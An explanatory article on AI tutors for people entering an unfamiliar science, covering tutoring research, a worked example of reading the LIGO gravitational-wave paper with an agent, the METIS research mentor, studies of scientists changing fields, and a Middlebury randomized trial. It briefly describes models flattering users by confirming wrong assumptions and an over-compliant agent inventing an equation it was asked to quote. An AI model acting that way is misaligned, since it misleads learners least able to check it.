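# AI Tutors for Newcomers to a Scientific Field: Benefits and Risks

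## Learning an unfamiliar science and what a tutor adds

An AI tutor is a language model that a person uses to explain a subject, ask questions about it, give feedback or guide study. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes replies to what a user types. People new to a science now use these models to choose and order their reading, to get through hard papers, and often to do the reasoning itself. Researchers are still working out whether this makes people competent sooner, and when it leaves them dependent on the models, misinformed or less skilled. Most of the trials described below tested models much weaker than those of December 2026.

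A newcomer, or novice, is someone who knows little about the field in question, whatever their standing elsewhere. A professor of physics who opens an immunology journal for the first time is a newcomer to immunology.

### What a newcomer lacks

The most visible gap is vocabulary. Immunologists call a T cell "naive" if it has not yet encountered the molecule it recognises, so even an ordinary word can mislead an outsider. A glossary helps with much of this, but it does less to give newcomers a sense of what matters. CAST's guideline for teachers, *Highlight and explore patterns, critical features, big ideas, and relationships*, lists that sense among the big differences between experts and novices in any domain. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) adds that experts' knowledge is "conditionalized", meaning that they remember facts together with the circumstances in which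 they apply. Experts also recall these facts with little effort. A newcomer may know the same fact but not recognise when it applies.

Experts also catch mistakes that newcomers miss. If a chatbot gives the concentration of free calcium inside a resting cell as 100 micromolar, a cell biologist will notice that the figure is about a thousand times too high.

Newcomers can also struggle to know what to ask. *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known* (Miyake and Norman, 1978) reports an experiment in which beginners asked more questions about easy material, while people with more knowledge asked more about hard material. Later studies of tutoring, reviewed in Kurt VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, are consistent with this. Medical students who had a tutor to themselves over a chat line, for a high-stakes physiology course, asked only about 3.3 substantial questions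 an hour. Weaker students often do not notice that they have failed to understand. In one of the reviewed studies, 45% of good learners' remarks about their own understanding were negative, compared with 15% for poor learners, who mostly assumed that they had understood.

Newcomers to a field need guidance most and are least able to check it. This is true with a human teacher too, but language models add other difficulties. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, argue that because models sound confident whether they are right or wrong, learners can overestimate both the tool and their own grasp of the material. Models also tend to confirm assumptions in a user's question, and newcomers' questions often contain wrong assumptions. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or praise users when it should correct them. Desvaux and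 colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence on how language models affect curiosity, and that much of their case extrapolates from research on search engines and study habits.

Newcomers can catch some errors on their own. A physicist new to biology can check the arithmetic in a paper, see whether a graph supports the sentence beneath it, or open the source that a chatbot cites. These checks catch contradictions and false references, but they rarely catch an explanation that is coherent and wrong.

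### What a tutor does

A tutor finds out what the learner knows, chooses and orders material, explains, questions, corrects, and gives less help as the learner improves. Human tutors do this less subtly than people often assume. In the studies VanLehn reviewed, tutors took their tasks from homework or a textbook, worked from simple to difficult, and typically moved on once the student had solved two or three problems of the same kind. They noticed which correct ideas a student lacked but seldom looked for misconceptions, and their teaching typically did not improve when researchers gave them a list of the student's misconceptions.

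A chatbot helps with this work when the learner asks. An agent can do some of it without being asked, because it is a language model that takes steps by itself, such as searching, opening papers, running code and keeping notes between sessions.

| Task | Chatbot, when asked | Agent, unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the learner knows | Sets a quiz, or relies on what the learner types | Reads the learner's drafts, code and earlier answers |
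| Choose material | Suggests papers or chapters | Searches for papers, opens them and compares them |
| Order it | Drafts a study plan | Revises the plan after each session |
| Explain | Explains at the level requested | Adds an explanation where the learner's work shows a gap |
| Question | Asks questions if told to | Returns to a weak point days later, using its notes |
| Correct | Checks the work that the learner submits | Checks work while it is under way |
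| Withdraw | Holds back if the learner tells it to | Reduces help as the learner succeeds, if its designers built it to |

With a chatbot, the learner has to start almost everything, and doing that well takes knowledge a newcomer lacks. An agent can take the first step instead. Cohn, Rayala and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning*, built one on OpenAI's GPT-5 for high-school students who were programming simulations of motion. It used the log of their actions in the software and what they typed to infer where their understanding failed. As the students mastered the tasks, it moved from probing questions towards suggesting actions and extending their reasoning. Eleven pairs of students used it, with no comparison group, so the trial showed that the design can run in a classroom but not how much it teaches.

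Scaffolding is temporary help that lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone. The tutor removes it as they improve, and this is the part that software most often omits. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish scaffolding from help in general by three properties: the tutor adjusts support to what the learner has shown, reduces it over time, and hands responsibility to the learner. A simple, long-standing rule is to give more support after the learner fails and less after the learner succeeds. Hou and colleagues found that almost no earlier tutor built on a language model does both; most fix one level of help in advance. Part of the reason is that a human tutor can wait for an answer and judge it, whereas a learner at a keyboard may ignore the question and write about something else.

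Knowing a science well does not guarantee being able to teach it. Inexperienced human tutors know their subject but explain too much. VanLehn reports that they tend to give a short lecture instead of letting the student work towards a better answer through dialogue, while experienced tutors leave as much of the work as possible to the student. A chatbot that answers every question in full behaves like the inexperienced tutor.

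### Doing the task and learning from it

Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while the AI is available. Competence is what that person can do without the AI, including on new problems and after time has passed. Hou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which beginning programmers with a code generator produced more code that ran but learned no more than others did. Learners who get less done can also learn about as much. Two of the pairs that Cohn and colleagues followed closely made similar gains from pre-test to post-test, although one had got much further with the tasks than the other.

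How much a tutor adds depends largely on whether the learner delegates, that is, has the AI do the work or the reasoning rather than explain it. Delegating is often sensible, since a biologist gains little from formatting a bibliography by hand. It becomes overreliance when a person accepts or depends on AI output that is wrong, or delegates work when the point was to do it themselves.

Relying on an AI can cause deskilling, in which people lose a skill they already had because the AI now does the work, or it can keep them from developing the skill at all. A statistician is deskilled if, after five years of letting an AI write every analysis, she can no longer write one herself. A biologist new to statistics who has the AI write every analysis from the first day never does the work that would have taught her the method. To show deskilling, a researcher needs to know how well the same people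 worked before the AI arrived. Newcomers have no earlier skill to measure, so the researcher has to compare those who learned with the AI against similar people who learned without it.

Competence still matters even if an AI is always available, because somebody has to judge whether its output is right. A person who has only ever worked with assistance has little basis for that judgment. For some chores, though, competence hardly matters.

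### How a trial measures the difference

People who choose to study with an AI tutor may be more motivated, richer or better prepared than those who don't, and any of these differences could explain a better exam result. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the researcher can attribute a difference in results to the condition. In a small trial, the groups can still differ by chance.

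Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers express the result in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is

d = (treated mean − control mean) / SD

In a hypothetical trial, 200 newcomers to genetics take a course, and about half are randomly assigned an AI tutor. All take the final test without AI. The tutored group averages 68 points and the control group 62, with a standard deviation (SD) of 12. The effect size is d = (68 − 62) / 12 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student scores higher than about 69% of the control group. With an SD of 24, the same six-point difference would give d = 0.25.

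The measured benefit of tutoring depends on the test and when it is given, as well as on the teaching. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* cites a 1982 review in which tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.84 SD on narrow tests that the researchers wrote themselves, but by 0.27 SD on broad standardized tests. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) compared a biology tutoring program from before language models were widely used with human tutors and with ordinary lessons alone, among 34 tenth-graders. Immediately after a session, the program's advantage over lessons alone was 0.71 SD and the human tutors' was 0.66. One to two weeks later, these had fallen to 0.36 and 0.39. Trials that test people only on the day of a session will therefore tend to overstate the tutor's lasting benefit.

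### What researchers knew before language models

The most famous estimate of tutoring's effect is two standard deviations (SD), or "two sigma", from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984). The paper drew on experiments by two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who randomly assigned schoolchildren to learn probability or cartography in one of three ways over three weeks. One group sat in a conventional class of about thirty. A second had the same class with mastery learning, in which students take a quiz, get help with what they missed and take another quiz. The third had a tutor. The average tutored child scored about 2 SD above the conventional class's average, higher than 98% of that class. Mastery learning without a tutor raised the average by about 1 SD.

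But the tutored children also had the extra quizzes and corrections. Bloom wrote that they needed very little corrective work, but Education Next went back to the dissertations and found otherwise. In Anania's experiment, tutored children scored 11 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three. Olney and colleagues estimated the tutor's contribution by subtracting the average effect of mastery learning alone (1.06 SD) from that of tutoring with mastery learning (1.91 SD), which leaves 0.85 SD for the tutor if the two effects add up. The tests were also narrow, and the doctoral students who ran the experiments had chosen topics that were new to the children, where large gains come more easily. Trials with newcomers also use unfamiliar topics, so a large effect in one of them needs the same caution. Education Next reports that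 across 96 randomized studies of tutoring in a 2020 review, the average effect was 0.37 SD and none reached 2 SD.

VanLehn's 2011 review compared human tutors with computer programs. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, it found that human tutoring had an effect of 0.79 standard deviations over no tutoring. Programs that gave feedback and hints on each step of a student's solution had an effect of 0.76, while those that responded only to the final answer had an effect of 0.31. Human conversation seems to have added little beyond what a program could provide by following the student's work closely. The results also suggest a weakness in the most common way of using a chatbot, in which a learner types a question and reads the answer, because the learner never shows the chatbot any steps it could give feedback on.

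### When help starts to hinder

These averages hide a difference between learners. Beginners do well with worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out step by step, but people who already know the method can do worse with them than without. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. According to *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026), it happens because advanced learners must process information they already have, which uses up attention. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned more when each line came with a modern translation and explanation, while Shakespeare experts learned more from the text alone.

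A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and three colleagues, summarised in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, found the same effect across 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants and 176 effect sizes. Learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 SD better with more support than with less, while those with much prior knowledge did 0.428 SD worse. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

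A learner's expertise is specific to the task and changes with practice. A physicist reading an immunology paper may need every term in the introduction explained but no help with the curve fitting. After a month of reading, the same physicist will need less help with introductions. No exact line separates low from high prior knowledge, as Learning & the Brain points out, so a tutor has to judge from the learner's work when to explain less.

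## A researcher reads a paper from another field with an AI agent

A researcher reading a paper from another field often gets stuck on a handful of sentences. Following up the references can take days, and much of what they contain is irrelevant to the paper. *Learn effectively from AI*, a Harvard Physics tutorial for working scientists, describes a quicker method, in which the reader asks a language model to explain only the passage they are stuck on. It is one of several tutorials on the site *How can AI make you a better scientist?*, which is written for readers ranging from people who have never tried AI to people who already run agents.

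In this example, a machine-learning researcher knows probability, signal processing and Fourier analysis (splitting a signal into its frequencies), but no relativity. A collaborator sends her the paper that announced the first direct detection of gravitational waves, because he wants to discuss whether newer machine-learning methods could improve the search for them.

In *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, Abbott (2016) reported for the LIGO and Virgo collaborations that LIGO's two detectors in the United States had picked up a signal from two merging black holes on September 14, 2015. A gravitational wave stretches and squeezes space as it passes, so each detector compares the lengths of its two 4 km arms. At its peak, the wave changed the difference between them by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, several hundred times less than the width of a proton. To find such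 a faint signal, physicists compared the data with about 250,000 templates, which are predicted waveforms for mergers with different masses and spins. This method, called matched filtering, gives a signal-to-noise ratio for each template, and the ratio for this merger was 24.

The researcher knows how matched filtering works in white noise, which is equally strong at every frequency. LIGO's noise is far from white, and she doesn't understand how the calculation accounts for that.

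### Preparing the question

According to Harvard Physics, most people would start by asking a chatbot to explain matched filtering in gravitational wave detection. They would get a competent textbook account that begins with white noise and never reaches the sentence they were stuck on. To avoid an explanation at the wrong level, the reader first tells the agent what she knows and where her knowledge stops. This depends on her judging that limit correctly, which newcomers often fail to do. She has an advantage because her own field is close to the part she finds difficult.

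She then gives the model the paper itself, so that its explanations rely more on the text and less on its training. For one sitting, a chat window with the PDF attached is enough. For regular use, Harvard Physics recommends Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, working in a folder on her computer. She adds a tool that fetches the paper's LaTeX source, the code in which physicists typeset their equations. Software that extracts text from a PDF can drop a subscript or garble an integral, and the model may then confidently explain an equation that isn't in the paper. As a test, she asks the agent to quote the sentence that defines the signal-to-noise ratio, with its equation.

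The test is flawed because Abbott's paper contains no such equation. It mentions that the search calculates the ratio and refers readers elsewhere for the method. The nearest formula only adjusts the ratio afterwards, to penalise data that fit the template badly. The agent should therefore reply that the equation is missing. An agent that tries too hard to comply could supply one from memory or quote the wrong formula, and a newcomer would have trouble noticing. The equation she needs is in a companion paper, *GW150914* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016), so she should add that to the folder too.

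Harvard Physics' sample prompt also contains a small mistake. It says the templates came from numerical relativity, meaning computer solutions of Einstein's equations. For black holes like these, the search used a method that combines such solutions with approximate formulas. The mistake doesn't affect the question about noise, but a model may answer without correcting this kind of assumption.

Next, the agent lists every term, symbol and result that the paper uses without explaining it to outsiders. For each, it gives the passage and one line on what the reader would need to know, but it doesn't start teaching yet. Harvard Physics adapted this step from a tool that critiques draft papers by playing a confused graduate student. The list shows her gaps she might not have noticed herself. For this paper, it might include "chirp mass" (a combination of the two masses that governs how fast the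 signal's pitch rises), "post-Newtonian" and "trials factor".

The reader then picks the item that blocks her, so that one question does not turn into a course on relativity. She can treat the templates as a fixed set of curves without learning how physicists computed them. Choosing well takes some judgment, because what she needs to learn depends on her goal. For example, the paper also describes a chi-squared test, which checks whether a candidate signal fits the template in each of several frequency bands. The test helps to reject bursts of noise that happen to score well, so she needs to understand it if she hopes to improve the search, but she can skip it if she only wants to follow the detection.

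### The noise weighting in numbers

The reader now asks the agent to quote the equation, explain it in terms of the signal processing she already knows, work through one example with about eight numbers, and stop. The small example lets her check the explanation instead of trusting it because it is fluent.

In the companion paper, Abbott and colleagues define the squared signal-to-noise ratio, ρ², by comparing the data s with a template h. Leaving out the part that slides the template along in time, their definition is

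ρ² = |⟨s|h⟩|² / ⟨h|h⟩, where ⟨s|h⟩ = 4 ∫ s̃(f) h̃*(f) / Sₙ(f) df

Here s̃(f) and h̃(f) are the strengths of the data and the template at frequency f, the asterisk marks a complex conjugate, and Sₙ(f) is the power of the detector's noise at that frequency. If the data hold a signal identical to the template, the signal's own contribution simplifies to

ρ² = 4 ∫ |h̃(f)|² / Sₙ(f) df

Each frequency therefore contributes its signal power divided by its noise power.

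Suppose the signal has power 4 in each of two frequency bands, while the noise has power 1 in the first band and 16 in the second. Up to a constant, the quiet band contributes 4/1 = 4 to the squared ratio and the noisy band contributes 4/16 = 0.25, for a total of 4.25. The noisy band contributes only about 6% of the total, although it holds half of the signal's power.

The link to signal processing is an operation called whitening, which divides everything in each band by the typical size of the noise there. That size, the square root of the noise's power, is 1 in the quiet band and 4 in the noisy one. After whitening, the noise has size 1 in both bands. The signal's amplitude, originally 2 in both, stays at 2 in the quiet band and falls to 0.5 in the noisy one. Squaring these amplitudes gives 4 and 0.25, as before. The reader can now use the white-noise filter she already understands.

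If the agent had said that the filter slides the template along the data, multiplies the two together and adds up the products, so the ratio grows with the amount of signal the template captures, the explanation would have read well and been correct for white noise. But it would have left out the noise weighting, and the reader would have concluded that the two bands matter equally.

She can test that conclusion by hand. An unweighted filter multiplies each band by the template's amplitude, 2. The signal's output is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8, or 64 when squared, and the noise power is 4 × 1 + 4 × 16 = 68. The squared ratio is 64/68, or about 0.94. The quiet band by itself gives 4, so adding the noisy band has made the detector worse. A sensible method could always leave out the noisy band, so something must be missing from the explanation.

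| Noise power in the two bands | Squared ratio with weighting | Squared ratio without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 and 16 | 4.25 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 100 | 4.04 | 0.16 |

The faulty explanation would sound right to this reader in particular because the two methods agree in white noise, the one case she already knows.

A reader who has the source text still needs such checks. Abbott's graph of detector noise shows amplitude, so a reader who takes the values 1 and 4 from it has to square them before dividing by them. In the companion paper, Abbott and colleagues write that one of the two programs that ran the search divides both the data and the template by the noise power. Taken literally, that would shrink the noisy band's contribution to (2/16)², or about 0.016. Dividing each by the noise amplitude gives 0.25, which agrees with their equation. An agent could quote the sentence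 accurately and still mislead the reader, who could find the problem with two lines of arithmetic.

### The quiz and the notes

After the explanation, the agent asks three questions of increasing difficulty. The reader has to recall the formula, explain why the noise spectrum appears in it, and predict what happens when the noise changes or when most of a template's energy falls in a noisy band. The agent waits for her answers and then points out gaps in her understanding as well as errors in algebra. People often think they have understood an explanation because they could follow it, and the quiz is meant to catch this mistake.

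This is also the only step the reader does without help, so it comes closest to testing competence. But it comes only minutes after the explanation, and early gains can fade, as they did in the biology trial by Olney and colleagues. Repeating the questions at the start of the next session would be a better test. Using the same model to explain and grade is another weakness, because a model that left the noise weighting out of its explanation may accept an answer that also leaves it out.

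Finally, the reader saves what she learned in a file called learning.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The file lists what she already knows, what she is studying now, and the questions she got stuck on, each with the explanation that helped her understand. Without the file, she might come back a week later, having forgotten half of what she learned, and ask the same questions again. Harvard Physics recommends writing these entries in the reader's own voice, but its sample prompt has the agent write them. She would do better to write them herself, because putting an idea into words is part of learning it. She should also check old entries, since a mistake in the file will affect every later session.

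The workflow fits the agent's help closely to the reader, but it includes no instruction for the agent to help less as she improves. Under the definition Hou and colleagues use, the workflow becomes scaffolding only if she adds that instruction.

The Harvard Physics tutorial promises understanding in minutes instead of days, and predicts that by the third or fourth paper, what once took an afternoon will take no longer than a coffee break. It says a model given the source is "dramatically more reliable" than one answering from training alone, and that how people ask matters more than which model they use. These are a practitioner's judgments, and the tutorial includes no trial to support them. To test them, a researcher could randomly assign outsiders to read the same paper with the workflow, with an ordinary chatbot or with the references alone, and then examine them a week later without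 AI.

Other scientists at Harvard are more guarded about reliability. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that members of a panel credited AI with speeding up research as much as tenfold. It adds that the systems still make errors and need close supervision by experts, but in the LIGO example the only person supervising the AI is a newcomer.

### METIS, a mentor for research writing

*METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an agent built to guide undergraduates through producing a paper of their own, from a rough idea to a conference submission. The agent can search the literature and any documents the student attaches, look up advice in a curated collection of research guides, and check the design of an experiment. It also keeps a memory of the conversation. It infers from what the student writes which of six stages the project has reached, from having no idea yet to preparing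 the final version, and adjusts its advice to that stage.

METIS's written instructions set out much of its teaching method. Questions should make up 30% to 50% of a reply and guidance the rest, but METIS should switch to direct advice if the questions aren't helping. The first plan may cover no more than 14 days. METIS offers longer plans only after the student has, among other things, kept a log of predictions and reproduced a published figure or measurement. Before an experiment, the student has to write down the hypothesis, the result that would disprove it and the point at which to stop. The instructions also forbid METIS to do the student's work.

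Kumar and colleagues compared METIS with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two general-purpose models from 2025 that could both search the web and documents. They wrote 90 prompts like those a student might send, 15 for each stage. Three other language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2-exp and Grok 4 Fast) then picked the better reply. Excluding ties, the judges preferred METIS to Claude in 71% of comparisons and to GPT-5 in 54%. With so few prompts, 54% is compatible with no difference, and Kumar and colleagues call the advantage over GPT-5 only suggestive. METIS did best in the later stages, where most of its advice concerned a paper attached to the prompt.

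It is hard to tell which part of METIS helped. Its collection of research guides was the only tool that the other two systems lacked, but METIS won only 7 of 15 decided comparisons with GPT-5 when it used the guides, compared with 40 of 66 when it did not. Kumar and colleagues suggest that METIS used the guides mainly for vague, early-stage questions, which are harder to answer well, but whether this explains the gap cannot be determined from their logs.

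The students in the evaluation were also language models. The three judges also rated each reply from the point of view of an imagined student, on a scale from 0 to 2, and METIS scored higher than both rivals across the stages. In five longer conversations, its final score was 0.088 points above GPT-5's and about level with Claude's. It needed 1.4 turns on average to reach a passing score, whereas GPT-5 always reached it in one. The scoring favoured replies that a student could act on within one to three days, so a tutor that made the student think for a while first could lose points even if the student learned more.

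The METIS evaluation involved real people only in a survey. Fifty testers used METIS for a median of 24 hours, rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average, and mostly said they would use it again. The survey had no comparison group and the testers took no test, so the evaluation doesn't show whether METIS teaches anyone to do research.

### Publishing in new fields since 2023

If AI makes unfamiliar fields easier to enter, more scientists may publish outside their own, where their work has traditionally fared worse. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* describes research in which work further from a scientist's previous subject was less likely to be published and had less impact, regardless of career stage.

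The clearest evidence that scientists are entering new fields more often comes from *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in at least one field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. If the trend from before 2023 had continued, the share would have been about 29%. Established scientists moved furthest from the literature they usually cited, while junior scientists changed little. People entering a new field are therefore often experts in another, like the machine-learning researcher reading the LIGO paper.

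AI may not have caused the rise in exploration. Zheng and colleagues could not observe who used AI, so they estimated how much of each scientist's recent writing resembled a language model's. Scientists with more AI-like text already worked across more fields before 2023, and the gap then widened. The study may also exaggerate the rise because it included only scientists with at least three papers from 2023 to 2025, and anyone who publishes more has more chances to enter a new field. But the rise remained when Zheng and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers.

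Publishing a paper in a new field doesn't show that a scientist has mastered the subject, because a co-author may have supplied the knowledge. The share of papers with at least one collaborator from another field rose from 70.1% in 2022 to 76.0% in 2025. But among scientists whose writing looked more AI-generated, the range of their own work depended less on the range of their collaborators' fields. This fits with AI replacing some of what colleagues used to explain, though it is only a correlation.

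A smaller study found less movement. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) sampled 47,959 articles from six fields and traced the earlier work of 1,754 of their authors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the range of topics in an author's previous five years of work was 0.033 higher in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014. When they counted only each author's last ten papers, the increase fell to 0.017 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so some of the apparent broadening may come from scientists publishing more. They found no systematic break from earlier trends after 2022, and no clear sign that recent changes were larger in subfields where AI was already common. However, they measured the breadth of an author's work, which a first paper in a new field may barely change.

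Citations partly show how widely scientists draw on other fields. In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) compared each author's work in a field across years, using about two million papers published from 2021 to 2024. Papers with more AI-like text cited a wider range of fields throughout the period, but by 2024 the association was less than half as strong as in 2022. Yan and Ni suggest that AI may mainly help authors combine literature close to their own subject. The association may instead have weakened because the meaning of the measure changed, since before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 it mostly picked up a standardised style of writing.

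The broadest of these studies, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), found little change overall in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. Some words, such as "underscore", became much more common after 2022, but most other trends continued. The variety of topics held steady in mathematics and physics. In computer science it had been shrinking since well before 2022, and an apparent drop in biomedicine came largely from standard text about licences and authors' contributions.

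This does not contradict the rise that Zheng and colleagues found, because Bekkerman and colleagues did not follow individual scientists. If a thousand physicists wrote their first biology papers and a thousand biologists wrote their first physics papers, there would be two thousand newcomers, but the mix of topics in the literature could stay the same.

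## Undergraduates study gene editing, carbon capture and blockchain with ChatGPT

A randomized trial at Middlebury College in Vermont tested understanding directly, which publication records can't do. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that students who could use ChatGPT while studying an unfamiliar technical subject did slightly better on tests taken without it, both straight afterwards and a week later. A Brazilian trial that tested students after 45 days found the opposite.

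### Thirty-five minutes on a new subject

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes recruited 211 undergraduates for "a study on learning", without mentioning AI. They randomly assigned each student one of three subjects: CRISPR, a method of editing genes; carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from factory exhaust or the open air; or blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin. On average, the students rated their knowledge of the subject at 1.5 out of 10 and answered 30% of the opening questions correctly. They were new to these subjects but practised learners, with an average SAT score near the 92nd percentile. More than 80% of students at the college already used AI.

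Every student received an introductory text of about 1,300 words and had up to 35 minutes to study the subject and write an essay of about 500 words. One essay question was which of three barriers to carbon capture is the most important to overcome first. About half the students worked in a room where they could use any AI, and ChatGPT was already open, running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The others could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website, but no AI.

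Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. A week later, 204 of the students came back, answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay, again without help. Contractor and Reyes had not told them to expect more tests, and only about 5% had looked anything up in the meantime. Each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, to encourage effort.

### The results

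| Measure | Average without AI | Difference with access to AI | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at once (5 questions) | 56.3% | +6.7 percentage points | 0.27 |
| Test a week later (10 questions) | 49.5% | +5.1 percentage points | 0.27 |
| Self-rated knowledge at once | 4.8 out of 10 | +0.02 | – |
| Self-rated knowledge a week later | 3.8 out of 10 | +0.18 | – |

Access to AI raised scores by about a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second. About three quarters of the gain remained after a week when measured in percentage points, but all of it remained when measured in standard deviations. The measures differ because scores were less spread out on the second, longer test, with an SD of about 19 points compared with 25 on the first. Neither measures forgetting exactly, since the two tests had different questions. In an October 2026 revision, Contractor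 and Reyes describe the later gain as smaller.

These figures measure the effect of having access to AI, whether or not a student used it. About 67% of those with access used the ChatGPT account. If access made no difference to the other students, the effect on those who used it was 6.7 / 0.67 = 10 percentage points, or 0.40 SD.

The students with AI learned more but did not feel that they knew more. Desvaux and colleagues warned that a chatbot's confident explanations can make learners overestimate how well they understand a subject, but this trial showed no sign of that. After the second test, students without access to AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 percentage points, about five times the measured effect. Those with access guessed 3.8 points, which is close to the measured effect.

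The essays give weaker evidence. People with advanced degrees graded them without knowing who had used AI, and Contractor and Reyes averaged their marks with those of an AI grader, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first session, access to AI raised overall quality by 0.17 SD, too little to distinguish from no effect. The students wrote the second essay without AI, and those who had access to it in the first session did better on style and clarity (0.30 SD) and on relevance to the question (0.26 SD). Their 0.20 SD gain in overall quality could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes wrote in a March 2026 draft that graders rated the AI group's essays as higher-quality, but by July they reported little change in the first essays.

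### Less drafting and more reading

Students worked for about 33 minutes whether or not they had access to AI. Those with access spent a smaller share of that time on writing, including notes and planning (down 5.3 percentage points from 53.4%), and a larger share on reading and searching (up 4.4 points from 44.5%). They also enjoyed the task more, rating it 0.66 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

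It was unclear in advance whether less drafting would help, because people tend to remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read. Contractor and Reyes cited research on this tendency in their plan for the trial and called the likely effect of AI "theoretically ambiguous".

The extra time that students with ChatGPT spent reading and searching is probably too small to explain their whole 0.27 SD advantage. By the students' own estimates, it was about a minute and a half, or a tenth more than the other group spent. The students without AI improved by 1.02 SD over the session. Even if all of that improvement came from reading and searching, a tenth more would add only about 0.10 SD. ChatGPT's explanations may have made each minute of study more useful, but the trial did not measure that separately. The trial also does not show that enjoyment improved learning,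 since students may have liked having less to write.

### Explaining the subject or writing the essay

Contractor and Reyes used another language model, Claude Opus 4, to label the students' conversations with ChatGPT. It labelled each one by whether ChatGPT had worked with the student, mostly by explaining, or had done the work for the student. One student asked what "proposing a new block" means in a blockchain. Another asked for a complete essay of at least 500 words, pasted a lightly edited version back into the chat and asked how many words it had.

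The table compares each kind of user with all the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of ChatGPT | Test at once | Test a week later | Essay quality at once | Essay quality a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly to explain | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Mostly to write | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in better essays while they could use it, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who never had access. An AI detector attributed 54% of the text in their first essays to AI, compared with 21% for students who mainly asked ChatGPT for explanations.

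The two kinds of user differed much less clearly on the tests. Both scored above the students without AI, and a week later their scores differed by only 0.10 SD. The groups were small, with 43 students in the first and 29 in the second, including some who counted in both. The margin of error on each estimate was at least 0.30 SD, so a difference of 0.10 SD could easily be due to chance.

Even a clear difference would not show that asking for explanations causes more learning. Students were randomly assigned access to AI, but they chose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the subject and would probably have learned more even without AI. Contractor and Reyes could adjust for grades and earlier test scores but not for interest. They also could not identify which students in the room without AI would have asked ChatGPT for an essay, so they had to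 compare each kind of user with everyone in that room. To test whether asking for explanations causes more learning, a researcher would have to randomly assign some students to ask only for explanations and others to ask only for drafts.

The local newspaper made the finding sound firmer. The Addison Independent's *Research at Middlebury reveals nuanced story about AI use* (2026) reported that some uses of AI helped only in the short term, while using it differently "actually improved learning in the long term", though the long term in this case was one week.

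### Reasons for caution

The trial was small for the effect it found. When Contractor and Reyes registered it in April 2025, they calculated that 200 students would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40 SD. By the same calculation, they had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.27 SD. Trials like this tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because only the larger estimates can be distinguished from chance. For the first test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.51 SD.

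That test also had only five questions, so one lucky guess could raise a student's score by 20 percentage points. Guessing adds noise to both groups' scores without favouring either, but cheating may have favoured the students with AI. About 5% of students without AI and 17% of those with it were caught breaking the rules by proctors or later admitted it. The rate was higher with AI perhaps because ChatGPT was still open on those students' computers. Students who broke the rules scored 17.4 percentage points higher than the others. If cheating explains that whole gap, it accounts for about 2.2 of the 6.7 points gained on the first test. Contractor and Reyes call this share modest, although it is a third of the effect. The second test is better evidence because it had twice as many questions and came a week after the violations.

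Results for the individual subjects are less consistent. On the first test, access to AI raised scores by 0.21 SD for blockchain, 0.34 for CRISPR and 0.42 for carbon capture. A week later, the gains were 0.14, 0.33 and 0.06, respectively. Each group had only about 30 to 40 students, so such swings are unsurprising and don't show that AI explains gene editing better than carbon capture.

Stronger students seem to have gained more. In the quarter of students with the lowest college grades, access to AI raised scores on the first test by 0.05 SD, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 SD in the other three quarters. Results by SAT score were similar, with a gain of 0.06 SD in the lowest quarter and a peak of 0.40 SD in the third. These groups are small too. Stronger students may have gained more because a chatbot mostly responds to questions, and they may ask better ones. Even the lowest quarter had an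 average SAT score near the 75th percentile, so the trial provides little evidence about how AI affects students who struggle academically.

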